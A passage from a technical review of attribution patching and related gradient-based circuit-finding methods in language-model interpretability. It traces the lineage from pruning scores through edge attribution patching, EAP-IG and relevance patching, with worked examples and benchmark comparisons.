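He compared the estimates with the results of actual patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for head outputs, for the queries, keys and values that heads use to compute attention, and for most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. These results come from one circuit in one small model, but there are good reasons to expect the residual stream to be difficult to estimate.

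One of them is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each component reads it. In a two-dimensional version that scales every vector to length 1, moving from a corrupted stream of (1, 0) to a clean stream of (0, 1) changes the normalised output by (−1, 1). The gradient at (1, 0) is zero along the vector's own direction, because changing the vector's length does not change the output. The estimated change is therefore (0, 1), which adds the clean content without removing the corrupted content. A single head's output mostly avoids this problem because it is small and nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant, which is reasonable as long as the model does not use normalisation to compute anything.

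He offers a guess about the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There may be nothing meaningful halfway between two tokens, so there is no reason to expect a linear approximation between them to be accurate.

The error in the linear approximation is occasionally useful. When a true patch disables a name-mover head, the backup heads compensate in a strongly nonlinear way. A linear estimate tends to miss this compensation, so it still identifies the head as important, though the estimate's sign may be wrong.

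### What Nanda credited, and what pruning researchers already had

Nanda acknowledges two sources for attribution patching. He says the causal tracing work of Meng and colleagues heavily influenced the patching half. For the gradient half, he cites integrated gradients, which he calls his favourite method of its kind and says transfers easily from inputs to internal activations. He also credits "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", an article to which he had a personal link through Olah, with treating hidden activations as worth studying in their own right, which he considers to be in the same spirit as patching.

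He claims only that he had not come across work that used gradients specifically to approximate the small, counterfactual changes of patching. His post also includes a variant without a corrupted prompt, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. He describes it as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero, so it is gradient times input in the original sense.

His short overview of related work leaves out pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Researchers there had used almost the same expression since 2016. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to delete whole channels from image classifiers with as little damage as possible. Ideally they would have switched off every channel in turn and recorded the change in the loss, a procedure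 they called the oracle. But the classifier VGG-16 has 4,224 channels, and they wanted a fresh ranking after each deletion. So they expanded the loss $C$ as a function of the channel's output $h$:

$$C(h = 0) - C(h) \approx -\,h\cdot\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}$$

and ranked channels by the absolute value of the right-hand side. This is the noising version of attribution patching with a corrupted activation of zero. (They also called a channel's importance its "saliency", although they weren't making heatmaps.)

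A predecessor of this approach is Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that LeCun and colleagues published in 1990. They also used a Taylor expansion, but dropped the first-order term because gradients average roughly zero once training has converged. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the term is zero only on average and can be large on individual examples, so its typical absolute size is still informative.

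They then compared the estimated ranking with the oracle's, a test that attribution patching would also need years later. On four combinations of network and fine-tuning dataset, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.78, where 1 means identical order. They had to rescale the scores within each layer to get these figures. On VGG-16, fine-tuned to recognise birds, the correlation across layers was only 0.14 with raw scores, against 0.73 after rescaling. Attribution patching as Nanda defines it does not include this rescaling, and it is unclear how much that matters when the metric is a logit difference. Within single layers of the same network, the correlation was highest in the first, at 0.95. That fits poorly with Nanda's expectation that the estimate works best near the output, though a convolutional network with a zero baseline is a rather different case.

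Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought the score to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$ with the value 1 and asked how sensitive the loss was to that gate. By the chain rule,

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

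where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the loss on example $x$. They note that this is equivalent to the score of Molchanov and colleagues, and found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging, because positive and negative examples otherwise cancel. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could delete about 40% of the heads in the language model BERT and 20% of those in a translation model before performance noticeably suffered.

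They also tried removing heads in order of their measured individual effects, which worked worse than using the gradient score, even though that score is only an approximation. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) likewise reports that measured accuracy differences gave a much poorer pruning order than its path-averaged score, which was about as good as the Taylor score. This is probably because removing one head barely changes a model's accuracy, so the measured order is mostly noise. In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and half of those removals improved the translations. The gradient score picks up effects on individual examples even when the overall accuracy stays the same.

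Strictly speaking, Nanda's claim holds, since the pruning researchers were approximating deletion and he was approximating a swap between two matched prompts. But the central idea, using a Taylor expansion to avoid intervening on each hidden unit separately, was already well established in pruning, so attribution patching looks like a rediscovery. *AtP*, which Nanda later co-authored, credits the expansion to Molchanov and colleagues and to an independent 2016 paper by Figurnov and colleagues, and also cites Michel and colleagues.

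### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ran the first prominent test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored edges, the connections between components, instead of the components themselves. Patching the edge from head A to head B changes A's contribution to B's input while every other component still receives A's original output.

Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the noising formula. It multiplies the change in A's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to B's input. That gradient is the same for all edges into B, so one backward pass is again enough. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average these values over many prompt pairs, and keep the top $k$ edges as the circuit.

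The main competitor was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), published earlier in 2023 by a group that included Conmy. ACDC tests the network's edges with activation patching and removes those that have little effect on the output. Syed and colleagues used as their standard the circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: IOI, a "greater-than" task with years, and completing the documentation of Python functions ("docstring"). For each $k$, they recorded how many of the circuit's edges EAP recovered and how many others it wrongly included.

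EAP outperformed ACDC on IOI and greater-than, but ACDC did better on docstring when its metric was KL divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities change. Within the previous year, ACDC had outperformed HISP, which is based on the head-importance score of Michel and colleagues and, like EAP, is related to the Taylor formula.

EAP cannot use KL divergence in the same way. The divergence between the clean model's output and itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would get a score of zero. This is the same failure as in the second row of the table above, but it affects all edges at once.

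### How a weak estimate can rank well

Syed and colleagues then compared each edge's estimated effect with its true effect on the docstring task. A straight-line fit to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope alone does not justify that conclusion. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and any noisy estimate with that correlation and the right overall spread would produce a slope of about 0.52. Their closer look at the outliers provides better evidence. When they gradually moved an edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose at first and then flattened, so the initial gradient exaggerated the final change.

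Scores this poor can still identify circuits. Suppose 1,000 edges have no effect and three have true effects of 1, 1 and −1. A method scores the thousand at zero and the other three at 2, 0.5 and 1. The first of these three estimates is twice the true size, the second is half the true size and the third has the wrong sign, so $R^2$ is only about 0.14. Sorting by absolute score still puts the right three edges at the top.

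Real circuits are somewhat like this. On IOI, the scores of edges in the circuit found by hand had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for all other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. With this gap, an error of a factor of two rarely moves an edge across the cutoff. Errors matter when they shrink a large effect to almost nothing.

The two results are hard to combine, though, because Syed and colleagues ran the accuracy check on docstring, the one task on which EAP underperformed. They chose docstring because the model is small, and the $R^2$ may have been better on IOI and greater-than. They also acknowledge that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included irrelevant ones. For practical use, they suggest running EAP first to discard most edges and then ACDC on the rest, which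 did better on docstring than EAP alone.

### Two kinds of false negative

Kramár and colleagues measured true patching effects instead of relying on hand-found circuits. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked how many runs it takes to find the components with the largest true effects if one ranks components by an estimate and patches them in that order. Patching exposes the false positives in this procedure, so they concentrated on false negatives and found two common causes.

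Saturated attention is one case where the linear estimate fails. A head turns attention scores into weights with a softmax, so when a single score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a patch to a key lowers one score from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.02.

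Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing exactly the new attention weights that each patched query or key would produce, and applying the gradient only from there onwards. In the example, this replaces the estimate of 0.02 with the true drop of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose a patch changes the metric by +5 directly and by −4.5 through a later layer, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient estimates the later-layer effect as −4.99, about 11% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look fifty times less important than it is.

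To fix this, they introduced GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is the one carrying the −4.99, the estimate rises to 5 and the component stands out. The extra computation of one backward pass per layer is noticeable but still small compared with patching everything. The method with both repairs is called AtP\*.

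Plain attribution patching found the important components with fewer runs than any of the alternatives tested, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups. AtP\* did better still. Most of the improvement for attention came from the softmax repair. GradDrop helped with a few badly underrated neurons, but it was less useful when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations tended to be specific to one pair. The AtP\* paper also tested two unrelated passages of text as the clean and corrupted prompts, which should be harder for a local approximation, but performance dropped only a little.

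Because no repair guarantees catching every effect, they added a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still undetected.

These results concern only how components rank by effect size. Kramár and colleagues did not assess how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones, and they tested heads and neurons, not whole layers or residual streams. For those larger components they recommend ordinary activation patching, which is consistent with Nanda's experience on IOI.

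### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied edge scores to much larger graphs, usually averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at a single point. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, computed the scores for models including Llama-3.1-8B, whose graph has more than 1.5 million edges. Sun kept the scores of all edges instead of extracting one small circuit, and used them to examine whether a model relies on the same edges across variants of a task.

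In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 edges for each of the 64 combinations of lengths, and the rankings fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't matter in addition. Swapping the two lengths could also change the model's accuracy by more than 20%. The accuracy gap is a real inconsistency in the model's behaviour. The evidence about the edges is harder to judge, because a rank correlation over the whole graph depends mostly on the many edges with tiny scores, while attribution patching was tested mainly on the few highest-ranked edges.

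In pruning research, *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) still lists gradient and Taylor scores among the standard ways to decide which attention heads to remove. It argues that removing one head changes the gradients of the others and makes their scores outdated, so it recomputes the scores after every removal. Nanda had given the same warning about circuit searches, where every edit to a guessed circuit changes the gradients and requires new estimates.

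## Integrated gradients becomes a way to find circuits

Saturation can make attribution patching give a score of zero to an activation that fully controls the answer. Attribution researchers already knew about this problem and published a fix, integrated gradients, in 2017. Circuit researchers adopted it in 2024, and this inheritance is documented because they named their source and explained why the older method applied. It is less clear how much integrated gradients helps when applied inside the network.

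### Averaging the slope

Integrated gradients still multiplies a change by a slope, but it uses the average slope over the whole way from baseline to input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of input $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{b+\alpha(x-b)} d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline $b$ at $\alpha = 0$, the input $x$ at $\alpha = 1$, and blends of the two in between. If the baseline is a black image, the blends are darker copies of the photograph.

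For the metric $\min(1, 2a)$, with $a$ going from 0 to 1, a single gradient gave an estimate of 2 when taken at $a = 0$ and 0 when taken at $a = 1$. Instead, we can divide the interval into four equal parts and take the gradient at the midpoint of each. The gradient is 2 at 0.125 and 0.375, and 0 at 0.625 and 0.875, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the change in $a$, also 1, gives the true effect of 1. Going from 1 to 0 gives −1, which is also correct.

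The same averaging produces completeness. As $\alpha$ increases, $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $f$, so

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the scores account for the whole change in output, so we can read each score as one input's portion of that change. This property, completeness, also lets us check whether we have approximated the integral with enough steps. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, we need more. The 2017 paper found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though it used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

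Many other methods are complete too. Any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores with the right sum, and the 2017 paper chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Averaging over several paths is another option. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. A method from the economics of cost sharing switches the inputs one at a time, averages over both orders, and gives each input half. The paper admits that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about the proofs that single out integrated gradients, since each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. (Integrated gradients itself corresponds to a cost-sharing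 rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, so attribution researchers had inherited it as well.)

### From inputs to edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, set the formula for edge attribution patching (EAP) beside the one for gradient times input with a baseline:

$$\underbrace{(z_t - z_t')\cdot\nabla_t M}_{\text{score of token } t} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L}_{\text{score of edge } u\to v}$$

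A prime marks the value from the corrupted or baseline prompt, $M$ is the metric, and $L = -M$ is the loss. The two sign changes cancel. The remaining difference is that EAP takes the change from $u$ and the gradient from $v$. This doesn't matter because $u$'s output is added to $v$'s input. Hanna and colleagues call the formulas "essentially identical" and argue that zero gradients are a problem for both, so the same fix should work for both.

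Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. The model runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts, and a backward pass on each gives the gradient at $v$'s input. The average gradient is then multiplied by the full change in $u$'s output. No text corresponds to these blends, since a vector halfway between "John" and "Sally" is not the embedding of any name. With $m = 1$ the only "blend" is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$, which takes about five times as long.

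EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. EAP could not use it because the divergence has zero gradient on the clean prompt. On a blend, the model's output differs from its clean output, so the gradient is not zero. With $m = 5$, the last point is still the clean prompt, so only the other four contribute.

### More faithful circuits

Syed and colleagues had judged EAP by how well its circuits overlapped with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness instead. They kept the circuit's edges as they were on the clean prompt, gave every other edge its corrupted value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 0 matches the fully corrupted model, and a score of 1 matches the intact model. They ran the test on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, and hoped to reach a score of 0.85 with 1 or 2% of those edges.

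| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; activation patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but trail activation patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
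| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's do not |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful, EAP about half |

EAP failed on subject-verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. The researchers' procedure prunes such heads, so nothing was left when EAP selected 100 or 200 edges. Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable at the first MLP layer.

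The full score on category names may be misleading. Circuits built from actual patching effects didn't reach it, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer, which would make the circuit perform better but describe the model less accurately. On GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods differed, but the researchers only had enough compute to use 100 examples per task and couldn't run a comparison with activation patching.

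They also showed that high overlap with a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee high faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For greater-than, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. EAP's good results against ACDC rested on overlap, so they were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

### Why a rough average is enough

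The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG finds better circuits because it estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its scores correlated with the true effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlations were always lower. But its typical error was hardly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges matched the true ranking less closely than EAP's did. EAP-IG had a clear advantage only among the top 50 or so edges, but these may be the ones that matter, since a circuit contains few edges.

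Three steps of integrated gradients were enough to find faithful circuits, far fewer than the 20 to 300 recommended for attributing a prediction to its inputs. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding circuits may not require an accurate integral, and that two matched prompts are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

At Nanda's suggestion, they also tried averaging just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG did better only on subject-verb agreement. The two-gradient average is exactly right in the $\min(1, 2a)$ example, where the slopes at the two ends are 2 and 0. It would fail for an activation whose effect is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, since both gradients would be zero. The good results suggest that such cases are uncommon in these tasks, or at least rarely decide whether a circuit works. Much of the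 benefit of EAP-IG may therefore come from using gradients at more than one point, with the path itself mattering less.

### Blending inputs or blending activations

EAP-IG blends the two prompts at the input and computes the rest of the network from that blend. Marks and colleagues published a similar method the same year, for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, that blends activations instead. It runs the clean prompt, sets a component's output to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, and takes the gradient there. Components in different layers need separate runs because changing an earlier one would alter the later ones. The number of runs therefore grows with $m$ times the number of layers, whereas EAP-IG needs only $m$ runs.

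If we blend the output of a single component and leave everything else alone, the metric depends only on that output, so completeness makes the scores of its entries add up to the exact effect of patching it. One ordinary patch gives the same number in a single run, so blending takes fewer runs than patching only when we blend a whole layer at once. Completeness then guarantees only that the scores in the layer add up to the effect of patching all its components together. Suppose the metric is $a \cdot b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two heads in one layer, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Each head gets a score of ½, but patching either head alone into the corrupted run has an effect of 0, and corrupting either one in the clean run has an effect of −1.

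With blended inputs, completeness holds only at the token embeddings, where the blending happens. The scores of all edges leaving them add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts, apart from the error of using few steps. In later layers, activations do not move in a straight line at a steady rate, but the formula treats them as if they did. For example, let the input $x$ go from 0 to 1, a hidden activation be $a = x^2$ and the metric be $a^2$. The metric's whole change of 1 passes through $a$, but its gradient with respect to $a$ is $2a = 2x^2$, which averages ⅔ along the path, so $a$ gets a score of ⅔. Blending $a$ directly gives 1. So does conductance, the 2018 extension of integrated gradients to hidden units, because it multiplies the gradient by the actual change in $a$ at each step. Hanna and colleagues do not cite the conductance paper, and they use "completeness"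 to mean that a circuit leaves out no important component.

The loss did no visible harm in their experiments, where the input version found circuits about as faithful as those from the slower activation version. Another variant, from the circuit-finding software of Miller and colleagues, blends the activations of all layers at once. It is as fast as EAP-IG, but it doesn't account for layers disturbing one another, and it did worse on every task except IOI.

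### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until then, each research group had chosen its own tasks and its own version of faithfulness. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the easy and challenge parts of ARC, an existing test. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, but not every model is paired with every task.

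The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that no method gains from a single size that happens to favour it. One of its two main metrics is the area between the resulting curve and the line at 1, where zero is perfect and lower is better. It penalises a circuit for performing better than the model as well as worse. The other metric is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well.

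The table gives some of the published distances from the line at 1. The last column is the plain average over all eleven combinations of task and model, calculated from those scores.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.075 |
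| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.068 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.095 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, on both metrics. On this metric, its lead over plain EAP is small. It scored better on four combinations of task and model, worse on three and the same on four, and its better average depends on IOI on Qwen-2.5. Without that combination, EAP would be slightly ahead, at 0.068 against 0.073. Adding integrated gradients helped more consistently when the researchers scored whole components instead of edges, improving ten of the eleven results. Those circuits were much worse overall, because including a component counts all its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

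The benchmark also includes a small model trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit, so edge rankings can be checked against that circuit. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Blended activations scored highest at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for plain EAP and 0.71 for blended inputs.

Exact activation patching of every edge did not always outperform the approximations. It had the best score for IOI on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, much worse than the approximations. This may be because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests edges one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect. Gradient methods share the second limitation. Learning which edges to keep by training a mask over all of them at once might avoid it. This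 method was competitive where it ran, scoring 0.03 on IOI for both small models, but it needed too much memory for the larger ones.

Later entries improved on these methods mostly by making the scores more stable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches worked particularly well for finding circuits in a competition based on the benchmark. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contribution varied too much.

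### Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

All the EAP methods need a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one token for token, and the circuit they find depends on which corrupted prompt is used. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Beyond Patching*. Their spectral circuit analysis compares prompts that mean the same thing, and it uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas EAP-IG uses gradients with respect to activations.

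For each task they take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each and compute the gradient of the task's loss for every paraphrase. They average the five gradients for each prompt, which should cancel whatever depends on the wording. They then divide the model into blocks, such as all the attention heads in one layer, and apply a singular value decomposition to each block's 100 averaged gradients to find the few directions that account for 95% of their total squared length. They score each head by multiplying how consistently its block's gradients point the same way across prompts by the share of those main directions that falls on the head's own weights.

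The evaluation covered twelve tasks on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The researchers ranked the attention heads, patched the top $K$ and recorded how quickly the metric changed as $K$ grew. On GPT-2 small, the new method kept up with EAP-IG on nine tasks but fell behind on three, where it needed about 20 to 40 heads to achieve the same effect as EAP-IG with 5 to 15. On IOI, each method's top ten heads all belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Further down the list, the new method missed many of the duplicate-token heads, and its average precision over the whole ranking was 0.69, against 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. It also lagged on several Pythia tasks, and on the two greater-than tasks the metric was too unstable to judge any method.

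EAP-IG scores edges, but the comparison ranks heads, so the researchers had to add up the edge scores for each head. This may put EAP-IG at a disadvantage, because the benchmark found edges to be the better unit. *Beyond Patching* is also inconsistent about the direction of patching. It defines patching as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, but its figure captions describe the opposite, and the two directions can favour different heads.

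The ranking works without a corrupted prompt, but its loss is still a difference between right and wrong answers, such as the logit of "Turkmenistan" minus that of "Bhutan", and the wrong country comes from the corrupted prompt in the dataset. Testing the ranking also requires corrupted prompts. The paraphrases take work too. The researchers had a language model draft templates, then checked by hand and with scripts that the last token stayed the same and nothing gave the answer away. Their claim to need "strictly less supervision" than EAP is therefore doubtful, although paraphrases may be easier to write than matched corruptions for tasks that don't fit a template.

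Dropping the corrupted prompt also removes the path that integrated gradients needs. The new method takes gradients only at ordinary prompts and doesn't multiply them by any change, so it measures sensitivity. If a head's effect has levelled off on all the paraphrases, its gradients will be small, and it may get a low score for the same reason that a saturated pixel did in 2017.

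## Layer-wise relevance propagation becomes relevance patching

Integrated gradients deals with misleading gradients by averaging several of them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method two years older, needs only one backward pass but changes what that pass computes at each layer. In 2025, researchers from the Berlin group that developed LRP combined it with attribution patching and called the result relevance patching, or RelP.

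### Passing relevance backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide an image classifier's score among the pixels. The output starts with a relevance equal to the score $f(x)$, and each layer passes its relevance back to the layer below. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ splits it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its weighted sum:

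$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\cdot\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A neuron's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. If three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6, 4 and −2. The shares add up to the neuron's relevance, so the total stays at $f(x)$ in every layer. LRP researchers call this conservation. It is completeness applied to every layer, not just the input. In practice some relevance is lost. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that bias terms and the small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero each absorb a share.

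Conservation alone does not make the scores sensible. We could also split the 8 in proportion to the absolute contributions, which gives 4, 2.67 and 1.33. These scores still add up to 8, but the third input gets a positive score even though its contribution was negative. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so researchers have been able to write new rules for new kinds of layer.

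The method is closer to gradients than it looks. Write $z_k$ for the neuron's weighted sum, $a_k = g(z_k)$ for its output, and $\rho_k = R_k/a_k$ for its relevance per unit of activation, called the propagation coefficient. If we ignore biases, the rule above becomes the left-hand equation below, and ordinary backpropagation is on the right:

$$\rho_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\rho_k \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_k w_{ik}\,g'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

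The only difference is that LRP uses the ratio of the activation function's output to its input, while backpropagation uses the function's slope. For ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the ratio and slope are equal, so this version of LRP is gradient times input. The ratio and slope differ for the curved activation functions that most transformers use.

### Rules for transformers

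An early application of LRP to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), already scored internal parts of the model. It ranked attention heads and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest, because the ranking did not require scores for the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) then identified two places where gradient times input breaks conservation in a transformer.

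Normalisation causes the more severe break, because the gradient through it is almost zero along the vector's own direction. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that passes through is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x])$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant in the normalisation's denominator. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, that fraction is about one part in 100,000.

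In an attention head, the input affects the output through both the vectors that the head mixes and the weights it uses to mix them. Gradient times input counts both effects, so its attributions add up to the wrong total, with an error that depends on how the vectors and weights vary together.

Ali and colleagues repair both by treating the denominator and the attention weights as constants, fixed at their values in the run being explained. This makes both operations linear, so gradient times input conserves relevance through them. In code, this takes one `detach()` call for each quantity, which stops the gradient from flowing through it. MLP layers needed their own rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations had left out the activation functions in these layers.

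| Part of the transformer | Treated as constant | Problem it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The denominator | Relevance almost vanishing |
| Attention head | The attention weights | Totals distorted by the second route, through the weights |
| GELU or SiLU activation | The factor that multiplies the input | Relevance changing where the function curves |
| Product of two branches | Half of the product | Relevance doubling |

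The last rule is for gated MLP layers, found in models such as Llama, which multiply two branches $u$ and $v$. Gradient times input assigns the whole product $uv$ to each branch, for a total of $2uv$, so the rule halves the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that conservation then holds for the whole layer.

Under equal splitting, the scores for a product depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. Setting any one of the inputs to zero changes the output by 24, so the three removal effects add up to 72. Conservation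 requires the scores to add up to 24, so for products like this one, a method that satisfies it cannot also match the effects of all the single interventions.

The normalisation rule, which treats the scaling factor as a constant, also appears in work on attribution patching. Nanda suggested it when he discussed errors in the residual stream, a year after Ali and colleagues published it. In the earlier example of a patch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the plain gradient gave an estimated change of (0, 1) and missed the removal of the old content. Holding the denominator constant gives (−1, 1), which is exactly right, but only because the two vectors have the same length.

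### Replacing the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the attribution patching formula and replace its gradient with the propagation coefficient:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}})\cdot\rho$$

Here $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the activation on the original prompt, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the matched prompt, and the backward pass that gives $\rho$ starts from the metric on the original prompt. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The inheritance is well documented, since the paper names LRP as its source and has authors from both attribution research and mechanistic interpretability. They include Oliver Eberle, who also co-wrote *XAI for Transformers*, and Nanda, who is last author.

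The activation function GELU shows what the replacement does. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At $x = -0.75$, close to the lowest point of the curve, the output is −0.170 and the gradient is about 0.001. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so its coefficient is $\Phi(-0.75)$, about 0.227. The table compares the estimates for three replacement values.

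| Replace −0.75 with | True change in output | Estimate from gradient | Estimate from coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.011 |
| 0 | +0.170 | +0.001 | +0.170 |
| +0.75 | +0.750 | +0.001 | +0.340 |

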